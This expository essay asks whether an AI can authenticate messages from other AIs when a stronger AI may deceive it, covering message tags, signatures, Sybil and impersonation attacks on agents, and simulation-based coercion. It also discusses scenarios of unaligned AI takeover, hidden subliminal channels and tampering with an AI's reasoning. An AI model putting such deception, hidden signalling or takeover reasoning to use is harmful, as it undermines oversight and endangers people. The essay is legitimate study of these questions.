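# Whether a powerful AI could be sure that messages from other AIs are genuine when a more capable being might be deceiving it

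## What a genuine message is and what a deceiver might control

Message authentication is the part of cryptography that studies how a receiver can tell who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. The field developed to protect human correspondents from human forgers, and AI systems raise a harder version of the problem. A powerful AI may one day receive promises, warnings or offers from other AIs while a more capable being has reasons to deceive it. That being might know more mathematics than the receiver, have more computers, predict how the receiver will reason, or even have built the machine the receiver runs on. Whether the receiver could then be sure of anything about the message is a question for cryptography, epistemology and game theory.

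A milder form of the problem already exists. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now pass requests and results to one another, often with little evidence of who sent them. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often recognise each other by conversational context and role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate by writing the right text. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim, where a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims.

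The harder version involves three AIs, A, B and C. B receives the message "I will disarm if you do", which names A as its sender. B would gladly disarm together with A but would lose badly by disarming alone. C is more capable than both. It may want B to disarm alone, or it may have no interest in the matter, and B does not know which.

### Five things B might want to know

A message is genuine if it comes from the sender it names, arrives unaltered, and is not a replay of an earlier message. Whether the message is true and whether the sender means it are separate questions. A sincere message can still be false, since A may tell B that it will disarm, and intend to, but then find that it cannot.

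Freshness is easy to overlook. Suppose A made this offer two years ago and has since changed its mind. If C kept a copy, C can deliver it today, and it will still carry every mark of A's authorship. Senders usually guard against this by putting a timestamp and a number used only once (a "nonce") inside the protected part of the message. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the receiving gateway by default rejects any message whose timestamp falls outside a 300-second window or whose nonce it has seen before.

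*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) shows how these questions build on each other. If B believes that it shares a key only with A, and B sees a message encrypted under that key, B may conclude that A once said it. If B also believes the message is fresh, B may conclude that A believes it now. If B also believes that A is an authority on the subject, B may believe the message too. Every step needs a premise that the message itself does not supply. The second step is a problem for B because it holds only if senders believe what they send. The logic explicitly assumes this and covers only trustworthy parties. Without that assumption, B can conclude only that A said the message recently.

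The same gap appears in current agent systems. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, built a test set of 926 messages between agents, 712 of them false. A2A, Google's standard for communication between agents, let all 712 through because it authenticates the channel but doesn't check whether the content is true. Ghosh's own protocol, which requires evidence recorded by some party other than the sender, let through ten, each citing a real event that a later event had undone. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but whatever the figures, knowing who sent a message is different from knowing that it is true. Ghosh's protocol also doesn't verify the sender's intentions, which are what B most wants to know about an offer to disarm.

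If A is an AI, it may also be unclear what "A" refers to. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifying individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, because two instances of one system can behave differently if their instructions differ or if an attacker has hijacked one of them. So a message could come from the same model as A but not from the instance B has dealt with before. An attacker might alter an instance's identifier in transit, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a real one to its own instance.

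### What C might control

How much B can learn depends on what C already controls. This control can be divided into four levels, though C need not acquire them in order. For instance, C could steal A's key without interfering with the network.

At level one, C controls the channel. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gives the standard description of such an opponent, a saboteur who can obtain any message on the network, alter it, replay it, pose as someone else, and start conversations as an ordinary user. This saboteur can do damage without breaking any cipher. In the paper's simplest example, A sends B a secret that only B can decrypt, with A's name attached unencrypted, and B is supposed to confirm by returning the secret encrypted for the named sender. C intercepts the message, replaces A's name with its own and forwards it. B follows the rules and sends C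 the secret in a form that C can read. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part prevents this attack. However, the model favors the defenders in other respects by assuming that nobody can break the ciphers or tamper with the directory of public keys, and that only the owners know their private keys.

At level two, C can invent any number of identities. If B tries to check on A by asking other AIs, all of them might be identities that C controls. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network could meet in practice. B could give every supposed stranger a demanding computation at the same moment, to make it hard for one machine to pose as many. But a participant with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest one can still maintain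 a thousand identities, and if C is more capable than everyone else, it may well have that many more resources.

At level three, C controls the sender. It may have captured A, copied A's keys, or talked A into making the offer. The message then passes every test of origin, because it does come from A. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a weak version found in today's systems, the "confused deputy", in which an agent authenticates itself correctly but an attacker's input then steers it into using its privileges against the wrong target. *AgentDID* (2026), a scheme for agents to authenticate one another, treats forging an agent's identity and making a real agent report falsely as separate attacks. Monitoring A from outside may not help much. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an attacker can fully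 compromise an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal. They also describe the "rug pull", in which an agent behaves well until it has won approval and then abuses that trust, so A's good record is not decisive either.

At level four, C controls B's own hardware and senses. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* lists doctored web pages and manipulated sensor readings among known attacks on agents. With fuller control, C could set B's clock back so that an old message looks fresh, change the results of B's checks after B has run them, or place B in simulated surroundings. Cryptographic proofs offer no protection here because they assume that an honest user's machine works correctly. In the security definitions in *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook *Joy of Cryptography*, the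 intended victim always holds the secret key and runs the algorithms as specified.

### Why encryption does not identify the sender

Even at level one, encryption by itself doesn't prove who sent a message. It makes the message unreadable without a key, but a message that decrypts into something sensible may not have come from A, even if only A and B have the key. This is true of the one-time pad, which hides messages as well as any cipher could.

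To use the pad, A and B agree in advance on a secret key, a string of random bits as long as the message, and use it only once. A combines each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key by "exclusive or" (written ⊕), which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. B combines the result with the same key in the same way to recover the message. Suppose A has decided to refuse to disarm and its reply is three bits long. The first bit is 1 for "I will disarm if you do" and 0 for "I will not disarm", and the other two identify which of four weapons sites the reply concerns.

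| Step | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A's message | 010 | "I will not disarm", third site |
| Secret key | 011 | |
| What A transmits | 001 | Unreadable to C |
| What C passes on | 101 | First bit flipped |
| What B decrypts | 110 | "I will disarm if you do", third site |

C learns nothing about the message from the transmitted 001. Each of the eight possible messages would have produced it under exactly one of the eight equally likely keys, so C's best guess is the same as before. No amount of intelligence or computing power changes this. But C can still reverse the message without reading it. If *m* is the message, *k* the key and *e* the pattern of bits that C flips, B computes (*m* ⊕ *k* ⊕ *e*) ⊕ *k*, which equals *m* ⊕ *e* because the key cancels. C only has to know which position carries the yes or no, and formats are rarely secret. Simmons (1988) makes the same point in *A Natural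 Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, using a single encrypted bit that tells a broker to buy or sell.

*Non-Degenerate One-Time Pad and Unconditional Integrity of Perfectly Secret Messages* (Shafarenko, 2025) describes this as security for the sender and none for the receiver. Every possible string decrypts to something, so B has no assurance, even a probabilistic one, that the decrypted message is related to what A sent. An ordinary checksum does not fix this. If A adds a fourth bit recording whether the number of 1s is odd or even, C can flip that bit along with the first, and the check still passes. B needs the message to include something that C could not have produced or adjusted without the secret, which message tags and digital signatures are designed to provide.

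In the reverse arrangement, authentication without secrecy, A and B might be content for C to read all their messages, provided that C cannot add to them. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces this arrangement to plans for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The party hosting the monitoring channel wanted to read everything sent through it, to be sure that it carried only the agreed data, while the receiving party wanted to be sure that the host had not forged the data. A cipher with separate keys for encrypting and decrypting protects the receiving party, since the host can have the decryption key and still be unable to write an acceptable message. But it does not assure the host that the channel carries only the agreed data. Simmons showed that the sender and receiver can rig such a cipher so that two different encrypted texts decrypt to the same innocent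 message. The sender's choice between the two carries a hidden bit to the receiver, and the host, who sees only the expected message, has no practical way to detect it.

### How far the message should move B

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change B's mind, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Let B compare two explanations, that an honest A sent the message and that a deceiver did. Then

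odds of honesty after the message = odds before × (chance that an honest A sends it ÷ chance that a deceiver sends it).

If an honest A would always send this message, and a deceiver would send it with probability *d*, the message multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/*d*. If B starts at even odds and *d* = 1/10, the message raises the odds to ten to one, or about 91%. If the deceiver would also always send it, then *d* = 1 and the message is no evidence. The words "I will disarm if you do" on their own are close to this case, because a C that wants B to disarm has a strong reason to send them.

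Authentication helps by making *d* smaller. In a scheme Simmons gives, *d* is exactly one half. The two parties secretly toss coins beforehand to decide which of two suffixes must follow "buy" and which must follow "sell". A forger who doesn't know the results picks an acceptable message half the time, however much computing power he has. Longer secrets make *d* much smaller. But *d* has to cover every way C might have produced the message. Suppose a forger on the network would succeed once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, and B thinks that, if C is deceiving it, there is a 1% chance that C has captured A. In that 1% of cases the message passes every check, so *d* is about 1/100 however long the key is, and the message multiplies the odds by about a hundred.

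This also distinguishes being certain from being confident enough to act. Unless B was certain to begin with, it becomes certain only if *d* is exactly zero, meaning no deceiver at any of the four levels could have sent the message. A hundred to one is far from certainty, but B might still reasonably act on it, depending on what it stands to gain and lose. Even a proof that a cipher is secure does not make B certain that a message is genuine, because B can be sure of the theorem but unsure whether its situation meets the theorem's conditions.

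There are five main views of how sure B can be that a message from A is genuine, and they differ partly because they assume C has different levels of control. The most pessimistic is that a stronger being can always fake the evidence, since everything B knows about A reaches it through inputs that C could have supplied. The second is that cryptography settles who sent a message, because a forger needs a secret that it cannot get through cleverness alone. The third is that B should ignore who sent the message and check the claim itself, using evidence that is sound no matter who delivers it. The fourth is that A and B should inspect each other's code, so that B can work out what A will do without relying on its promises. The fifth is that B does not need to be sure, because cooperation requires only good enough odds.

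## The view that a stronger being can always fake the evidence

On this view, C could have supplied every message, sensor reading and record that B has about A, even if A does not exist. The chance *d* that a deceiver would produce B's evidence is then 1, and no message, however well protected, should change B's mind about whether A sent it.

### From Descartes' demon to counting copies

An early version of the argument appears in René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), where he imagines a powerful, cunning demon who deceives him about everything outside his mind, so that the sky, the earth and even his own hands are illusions. Later philosophers replaced the demon with a computer and the victim with a brain in a vat that receives the same nerve signals as a brain in a normal body. No test can expose either deception, because the deceiver would also supply the test's result.

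A common answer is that such deception is possible but the victim has no particular reason to believe it is happening. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) holds that a person can reasonably think it very unlikely that they are a lone deluded brain, even if their evidence cannot rule it out. So if B began by thinking total deception a million times less likely than an ordinary world, it should still think so after a message that fits both equally well. B cannot be certain that it isn't being deceived, but it can keep most of its confidence.

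A newer version of the argument concerns the starting odds. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it senses. For instance, it might aim to do what the programmers typing at its keyboard really want. A distant superintelligence could run a great many copies of this AI, none of which can tell that it is a copy. The most likely cause of the typing is then a simulation in which the superintelligence decides what the "programmers" want.

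The attack requires no contact, because the AI does the damage to itself by working out what a distant superintelligence would probably do. This happens only if the AI reasons about the causes of its sensations, expects distant superintelligences to care about events in its region, and has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. Yudkowsky points out that the superintelligence would rather make the AI expect the copies without running them, but the resources needed to run them would be small compared with the value of controlling everything the AI might later own.

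Suppose B is sure that C is running *N* copies of it, each with experiences exactly like B's own. That makes *N* + 1 candidates, of which one is the original. If B gives each the same weight, its chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1), which is one half with a single copy, 1% with 99 copies and about one in a million with a million. If B merely suspects that the copies exist, with probability *q*, its chance of being the original is

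(1 − *q*) + *q*/(*N* + 1).

With *q* at 1% and a million copies, this is about 99%. More copies can never lower it below 1 − *q*, so B should worry much more about whether anyone is running copies than about how many.

### Should B give every copy equal weight?

Elga defends equal weighting with a story. Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force tells him that it has made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender.

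In Elga's supporting argument, researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. That makes "heads, and I am Al" one-ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Elga argues that this ratio still holds if the researchers wake both men whatever the coin shows. But when both wake, the coin doesn't affect whether someone is Al or the duplicate, so "heads, and I am Al" must also be one-ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". Each man should therefore think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

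Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. Someone who already thought he was more likely to be Al would treat waking up as evidence of heads, so the claim that he learns nothing about the coin assumes equal weighting. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that equal weighting confuses risk with uncertainty. Knowing that a coin is fair gives a gambler a reason to put the chance of heads at one half, and someone who has no idea of the odds lacks that reason.

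Weatherson also shows that the rule gives contradictory answers when there are infinitely many copies. Morgan has two hidden serial numbers, one on each leg, and each could be any whole number. Whatever the left number is, only finitely many values of the right one are as small and infinitely many are larger, so by the rule the right number is almost certainly larger. The same reasoning starting from the right number implies that the left one is almost certainly larger. This is a bigger problem for the general rule than for B, who faces a finite *N*, though Weatherson thinks that merely potential infinities are enough to cause it.

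Other critics deny that an original and its copy have the same evidence. On some theories of knowledge, a person who really sees her hands has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if their experiences feel exactly alike. Weatherson (2003) argues along similar lines in *Are You a Sim?* that particular information about oneself should outweigh general proportions. If that is right, an undeceived B may have good grounds for trusting its surroundings. But B couldn't use those grounds to settle whether it is being deceived, because every copy would cite them with the same conviction.

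Equal weighting has a much larger effect, and is much harder to defend, if B applies it across possible worlds as well as within one. If B gives a possible world extra weight for every copy of B in it, a 1% suspicion that C runs a million copies becomes near-certainty, and B's chance of being the original falls from 99% to about one in ten thousand. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2021) argues that its author is probably living in a simulation, but warns against assuming that the discovery of many simulations would raise the odds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky credits with noticing the problem, objected on Arbital that an AI which keeps wrongly predicting that it is in a simulation should learn to stop. Yudkowsky answered that the belief might be true, because the superintelligence could really be running the copies, and a process that removes only false beliefs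 would then leave this one in place.

Equal weighting looks reasonable when B has good evidence that the copies exist, as Dr. Evil does, but much less convincing when it turns a faint suspicion into near-certainty.

### What the doubt does to a message

If C built B's surroundings, C may have invented A too. C can generate a pair of keys, list the public one under A's name in B's directory, and sign the offer to disarm with the private one, so that B's check of the signature succeeds. C can also invent the AIs that vouch for A and the record of every promise A has kept. C might even run a working A beside B. This would be the only A that B has ever dealt with, and its offer would be sincere, but its disarming would not affect any real weapons.

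B may still have reason to consider the offer. If B is the original, it can apply the ordinary checks. If B is a copy, it has no real weapons to give up, and its answer matters little unless C attaches consequences to it. So B can decide as though it were the original, even if it thinks the chance of that is one in a million. C can influence B's decision by rewarding or punishing copies, as the Philosophy Defense Force threatens to do.

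### Bargaining through simulations

Some people hope to put this kind of pressure on an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what humans want. Rolf Nelson suggested the idea in 2007, and *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives a detailed version. If humanity someday builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it could simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch what happens when an AI takes over. An AI that binds itself to leave humans alone, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, would get ten planets in the real universe. One that harms the humans or starts testing whether it is in a simulation would get at most a server to run on.

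An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would not know that its world was real. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if humans are simulating it. On these figures, it should spare humanity if it thinks the chance of such a simulation is above one in eleven. The AI would be acting on a promise from beings it has never met and cannot authenticate. Matolcsi wrote the essay partly to give an AI that reads it evidence that people would keep the promise.

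Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that the simulators could not pick out the right AI. Survivors in one history would not know which AIs had destroyed humanity in others. They could easily invent plausible civilizations, but most of these would never have existed. Similarly, it is easy to draw a plausible arrangement of gas in a box but very hard to draw one that traces back to gas squeezed into a corner. The reward would be spread over so many candidates that it would be worthless to any one AI. Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI need not match a real one, as long as neither can tell which it is. For example, if half of all civilizations succeed and each success simulates two takeovers, two-thirds of the AIs that have just taken over a world are in simulations.

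The two then discussed the matter privately while drawing up terms for a bet, and Soares conceded that the objection was mistaken. He also granted that simulators could wait until a real alien species built a dangerous AI, then test that one. But he still thinks the simulation adds nothing useful, since the aliens could openly offer to buy the survivors.

Another commenter raised the harder problem that AIs can run simulations too. If humanity has only a 1% chance of winning, AIs that won could run a tenth as many simulations as humanity would and still leave a young AI about 90% sure that no human was watching. Ten planets would then barely be worth the gamble. Matolcsi answered that providing the planets would take far more resources than running the simulations, and that people who want to save the Earth would offer more than AIs that have no special interest in it.

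Simulators might also want opposite things. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares note that some alien might be upset if the AI did *not* kill the humans. Elga worries about a similar conflict. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that would be tortured if they surrendered. The Defense Force could then make thousands, and Dr. Evil millions. If B knows nothing about who might be simulating it, the possible simulators' wishes may roughly cancel out, but not if B has reason to suspect C in particular and knows what C wants.

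Another objection relies on giving less weight to explanations that take longer to describe, a formal version of the preference for simple theories. Locating an AI in the real world requires specifying the laws of physics and a place. Locating one in a simulation seems to require specifying the laws, the civilization running the simulation, the computer and a place inside the simulation. Each extra binary digit halves an explanation's weight, so simulations start at a disadvantage. Defenders of the simulation argument reply that specifying a server on a distant planet may take no more digits than specifying Earth. No mind that fits inside the universe could run the programs needed to settle this, so the strength of the objection is hard to judge.

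### Would a fake give itself away?

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could keep a capable AI fooled for long. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, another part of the supplement, they imagine training an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. That belief would conflict with the tides, the orbits of the planets and the way ships vanish over the horizon, and a good reasoner would investigate the conflicts. Even if someone altered the neurons in a clever person's brain that represent the conclusion that the Earth is round, that person might notice that something kept stopping them from reaching it.

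They list more specific signs for simulations. The real world is big enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If the AI makes a superhumanly clever stock trade, a billion trades of human-level intelligence may follow within a day, which its operators would find very hard to fake.

These replies are aimed at human developers who hope to fool something smarter than they are, but B might be the one being fooled by something smarter. If C can run a billion human-level minds, it can simply run the traders, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a far-future civilization could probably build an excellent predictor with one false belief fixed in it. An AI may also have to decide before it can investigate, as Matolcsi's scheme is designed to ensure.

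They also reply that C may not be able to stay far ahead, and this reply does apply to B. They argue that the universe almost surely limits what technology can do, and that a superintelligence would probably approach the limit quickly by cosmic standards. Mature AIs that met in space would then be somewhat evenly matched. Faking a whole world for a rival that reasons as well as you do would be difficult and require a lot of resources, so this is a serious answer to the claim that a stronger being can *always* fake the evidence.

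It leaves several gaps, however. Two AIs with the same technology can have very different resources, and one that started a million years earlier may own far more matter and energy. A young AI remains vulnerable until it matures, and the offer to disarm could easily arrive before then. Equal ability does little to protect an AI if the other one built its hardware. And if B is already in a simulation, any ceiling it measures is part of the simulation, whose makers may live under different physics.

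### Whether total doubt undermines itself

That last possibility is a problem for the sceptic too. *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012) examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we should take seriously the idea that we live in a computer simulation, unless advanced civilizations are very rare or have little interest in simulating their ancestors. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about how powerful computers could become, but he also has to assume that we have no good evidence that our hands are real, since we could use such evidence to dismiss the idea. Birch asks how we could have good evidence about the limits of computing but not about our own bodies.

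B is in the same position. Its reasons for thinking that C could simulate it (what computers can do, how much energy C has, that C exists at all) came through the inputs it proposes to distrust. The sceptic can retreat to the claim that if B's evidence is sound, then simulations like B's world are common. Birch argues that no definite probability follows from this. Suppose you read in a letter that 60% of people carry a certain gene, but only non-carriers can count on getting an accurate letter. You have no reason to believe the 60% figure unless you already have reason to think you are a non-carrier, and in that case you shouldn't set your confidence by the figure alone.

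This objection doesn't rule out a more limited doubt. Elga recounts Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them sensations is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He has good evidence that such brains exist, and he can wonder whether he is one of them without giving up his other beliefs about the world. B could reason the same way if C's copies match the original exactly, because their picture of the world would then be as accurate as the original's.

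The two halves of the sceptical case are therefore hard to combine. If the copies match the original exactly, and nobody has deceived the original, then A exists and did send the message, and B can doubt only whether B is the recipient A had in mind. If C instead invents a world for each copy, A may be invented, but so may B's reasons for believing that the copies exist. B then knows that total deception is possible but has no grounds to call it likely, which is roughly the conclusion supported by Descartes' demon argument.

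### Mathematics that B computes for itself

Mathematics is the best candidate for something that C cannot fake. Thirteen times seven is 91 in any surroundings, and a computer inside a simulation can do the multiplication as well as one outside. C can hide a theorem from B or send B false ones, but if B checks a proof line by line, C's intelligence and B's surroundings make no difference. Descartes, however, wondered whether a powerful enough deceiver could make him go wrong every time he added two and three.

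Faked evidence is a practical worry for an AI whose hardware someone else controls. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could tamper with an AI's thinking so that it underestimates humanity's chance of building safe AI. An AI in the real world that made a low estimate could then not trust its own calculation. Matolcsi has ethical qualms about this tampering and thinks the scheme could work without it. However, the same tampering would also work on the result of a signature check.

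B could repeat the calculation using several methods. If faults are random and independent, and each repetition goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance that all *k* repetitions go wrong is *e*ᵏ, which soon becomes negligible as *k* grows. But C's interference would be neither random nor independent. However many checks B runs, it must finally judge whether they agree, and C only needs to alter that judgement and B's memory of reaching it. B might notice odd gaps in its reasoning, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but if C can edit B's conclusion, it may also be able to edit B's suspicion.

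B can therefore trust its own calculations even if it doubts its surroundings, but not if it doubts its hardware. Even a correct calculation can show B that a signature matches a key, but not that the key belongs to A, which B has to learn through its inputs.

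## The view that cryptography identifies a sender whatever the forger's intelligence

On this view, C's intelligence gives it little help in posing as A if B's machine works properly, A is real, and the two share a random secret that C does not know. C would need that secret to forge A's message, and it cannot deduce a random number by reasoning. The claim that a stronger being can always fake the evidence is most convincing when C built B's surroundings or hardware.

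Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, defend a broad version of this idea. They want humans to control advanced AI with hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is "provably impossible", and that checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it was hard. Like the pessimists, they think an opponent can easily manufacture most other evidence and manipulate beliefs, so they argue that only mathematical proof deserves absolute trust.

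They also expect advanced AIs to break codes as well as the best human hackers do, so they accept that some codes can be broken. Unconditional security holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while computational security holds only because some mathematical problem is too hard for the opponent to solve. B can have either kind, but unconditional security is much less convenient.

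### A tag that no amount of thinking can forge

Carter and Wegman (1981), in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*, introduced a provably secure way to authenticate messages. In the simplest scheme of this type, A and B agree on a prime number *p*, which C may know, and on two secret random numbers *a* and *b*, each smaller than *p*. They write each message as a number *m*, also smaller than *p*. A sends *m* together with

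tag = (*a* × *m* + *b*) modulo *p*,

where "modulo *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. B does the same calculation and accepts the message if the tags match.

Let *p* = 101, *a* = 17 and *b* = 42, and let 5 stand for "I will not disarm" and 6 for "I will disarm if you do". To refuse, A calculates 17 × 5 + 42 = 127, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 101, and sends the message 5 with the tag 26. C intercepts this and wants to turn the refusal into an offer. B will accept message 6 only with the tag 43, because 17 × 6 + 42 = 144, which leaves a remainder of 43.

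C knows that 5*a* + *b* leaves a remainder of 26. But for every possible *a* there is exactly one *b* that fits, and each pair gives a different tag for message 6:

| If *a* is | *b* must be | Tag on message 5 | Tag on message 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 28 |
| 17 (the real one) | 42 | 26 | 43 |
| 100 | 31 | 26 | 25 |

The full table has 101 rows, and the last column contains every number from 0 to 100 exactly once. C can write out the whole table in an instant, but nothing it has seen makes one row more likely than another. Its forgery therefore has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding, the same as a tag picked at random.

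Each part of the formula is necessary. Without *b*, the tag would be *a* × *m*, and C could find *a* by division. Without *a*, the tag would be *m* + *b*, and C could add 1 to both the message and the tag, much as it could flip a bit under the one-time pad. The modulus has to be prime because otherwise the effect of some message changes on the tag is too predictable. If it were 100, changing message 5 to 55 would add 50*a* to the tag, which leaves a remainder of 0 or 50, so C could guess the new tag half the time.

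With a prime of about 2¹²⁸, C's chance falls to about one in 3 × 10³⁸. C also can't test guesses in private, because only B's reaction reveals whether a guess was right. B would presumably stop listening after far fewer attempts, but even if B let C try a billion tags a second for the age of the universe, C's chance of succeeding would still be below one in 700 billion.

A prime of that size leaves room for only about 16 characters of text, but A can split a longer message into blocks *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ and send the tag *b* + *m*₁*a* + *m*₂*a*² + … + *m*ₙ*a*ⁿ, again modulo *p*. For any change C makes to the message, at most *n* values of *a* would make C's forged tag correct, so C's chance of success rises to at most *n* in *p*. For a message of one megabyte, this limit is still only about one in 2¹¹².

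### What the tag costs

A and B must share the secret numbers before C can interfere, and they need fresh ones for each message. Suppose A later does offer to disarm and tags message 6 with the same *a* and *b*. C has now seen the tags 26 and 43. Subtracting the first from the second gives *a* = 17, and C can then work out *b* and forge a tag for any message. This is because *a* and *b* describe a straight line, and each tag gives C one point on it. Every slope is still possible after one point, so C needs a second to find the line.

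A and B can halve the amount of secret numbers they use by keeping *a* and changing only *b*, since a new random *b* hides *a* each time. Even without this saving, each short message uses only 32 bytes of secret numbers, so a terabyte would cover about 31 billion messages. The hard part is getting the terabyte to B without C reading or replacing it. Many practical systems avoid this by using a cipher to stretch one short key into a long supply of numbers, but their security is then only computational, because it depends on the cipher.

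The numbers also have to be truly random. A program that generates numbers by calculation alone will produce the same ones whenever someone reruns it with the same inputs. If C has a copy of A and knows what A knew, C could run the copy and read off *a* and *b*. A therefore needs a physical source of randomness. Some chips already provide one, and Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that generates random numbers and stores keys.

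Sharing a secret has two further drawbacks. Each pair of correspondents needs its own, so a thousand AIs that all want to talk to each other need 499,500 secrets. B also cannot use the tag to prove to anyone else that A made the offer, because B could have calculated the tag itself.

### Signatures that strangers can check

Digital signatures avoid both drawbacks. A generates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. A thousand AIs need only a thousand pairs, and B can check a message from an AI it has never dealt with, provided B knows which public key belongs to that AI.

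Signatures rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to run backwards. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Rompel (1990), in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, describes a simple scheme due to Lamport that shows how a one-way function *f* can produce a signature. To sign a single three-bit message:

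1. A picks six long random numbers, two for each position in the message, one of them to stand for 0 and the other for 1. These are the private key.
2. A applies *f* to each number and publishes the six results as the public key.
3. To sign the message 010, A reveals the number for 0 in the first position, the number for 1 in the second and the number for 0 in the third.
4. B applies *f* to the three revealed numbers and compares the results with the public key.

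To change the first bit to 1, C needs the other number for the first position, which A has not revealed. C can see what *f* produces from that number, but it would have to run *f* backwards to find the number.

This key works only once. If A also signed 101, it would have revealed all six numbers, and C could sign any three-bit message. To send more messages, A can include in each one a short digest of a new public key, so that each signature also authenticates the key that checks the next. A function that produces such digests is called a hash function. It must be hard for C to find a different key with the same digest, or C could substitute its own key.

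Rompel sets a demanding standard for security. The forger may first ask A to sign any messages it likes, choosing each request after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger succeeds if it can then produce a valid signature on a single message that A did not sign, even a meaningless one. The standard suits this case because C could easily write to A under another name and collect signed replies.

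Even so, signatures are only computationally secure, because C can test its guesses in private against the public key. With unlimited computing power, it could apply *f* to every possible number until one gave the published result. No other design would prevent this, because if anyone can check a signature, C can run the check on every possible signature until one passes.

This makes signatures hard to defend by Tegmark and Omohundro's own standard. They argue that if a safety property of a finite computer can never be proved, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. A way to forge signatures is already known, and only the amount of computation required holds C back.

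### The assumption behind every signature

Rompel's main result is that secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions exist. The proof that secure signatures require one-way functions is short. Key generation uses a function that turns random bits into a public key. If C could run that function backwards, it could start from A's public key and find random bits that produce it. Those bits would also give C a private key that matches A's public key, which C could use to forge A's signatures. The function must therefore be one-way if the signatures are secure.

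The other direction is much harder, because a one-way function may be a poor hash function. Rompel gives the example of a function that takes two inputs, scrambles the first and ignores the second. It is one-way because nobody can recover the first input from the result, but it would be useless as a digest because anyone can change the second input without changing the result. Rompel's construction repairs such functions in stages. It starts by making some of the inputs with matching results hard to find, then most of them, and then nearly all. It then makes the output shorter than the input, as a digest must be.

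Moni Naor and Moti Yung had already shown how to build signatures from hash functions of this kind. Katz and Koo (2005) pointed out in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions* that nobody had published a complete proof of Rompel's part in the fifteen years since it appeared, though cryptographers had treated it as a fundamental result throughout. An AI whose safety depends on a theorem like this should probably check the proof for itself.

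The theorem means that if C finds a fast way to factor large numbers, B can still use signatures based on another one-way function, if one exists. But if C can reverse every easily computed function, no signature scheme will work. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist but have not proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

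The theorem concerns what happens as keys grow longer and the forger's resources grow at a limited rate, so B also can't tell from the theorem alone whether a key of a particular length will stop an opponent with C's resources.

### Trying every key

Physics gives a partial answer, at least for a C whose best method is to try every key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys but adds very little to A's work. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which depends on temperature and is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at the temperature of deep space.

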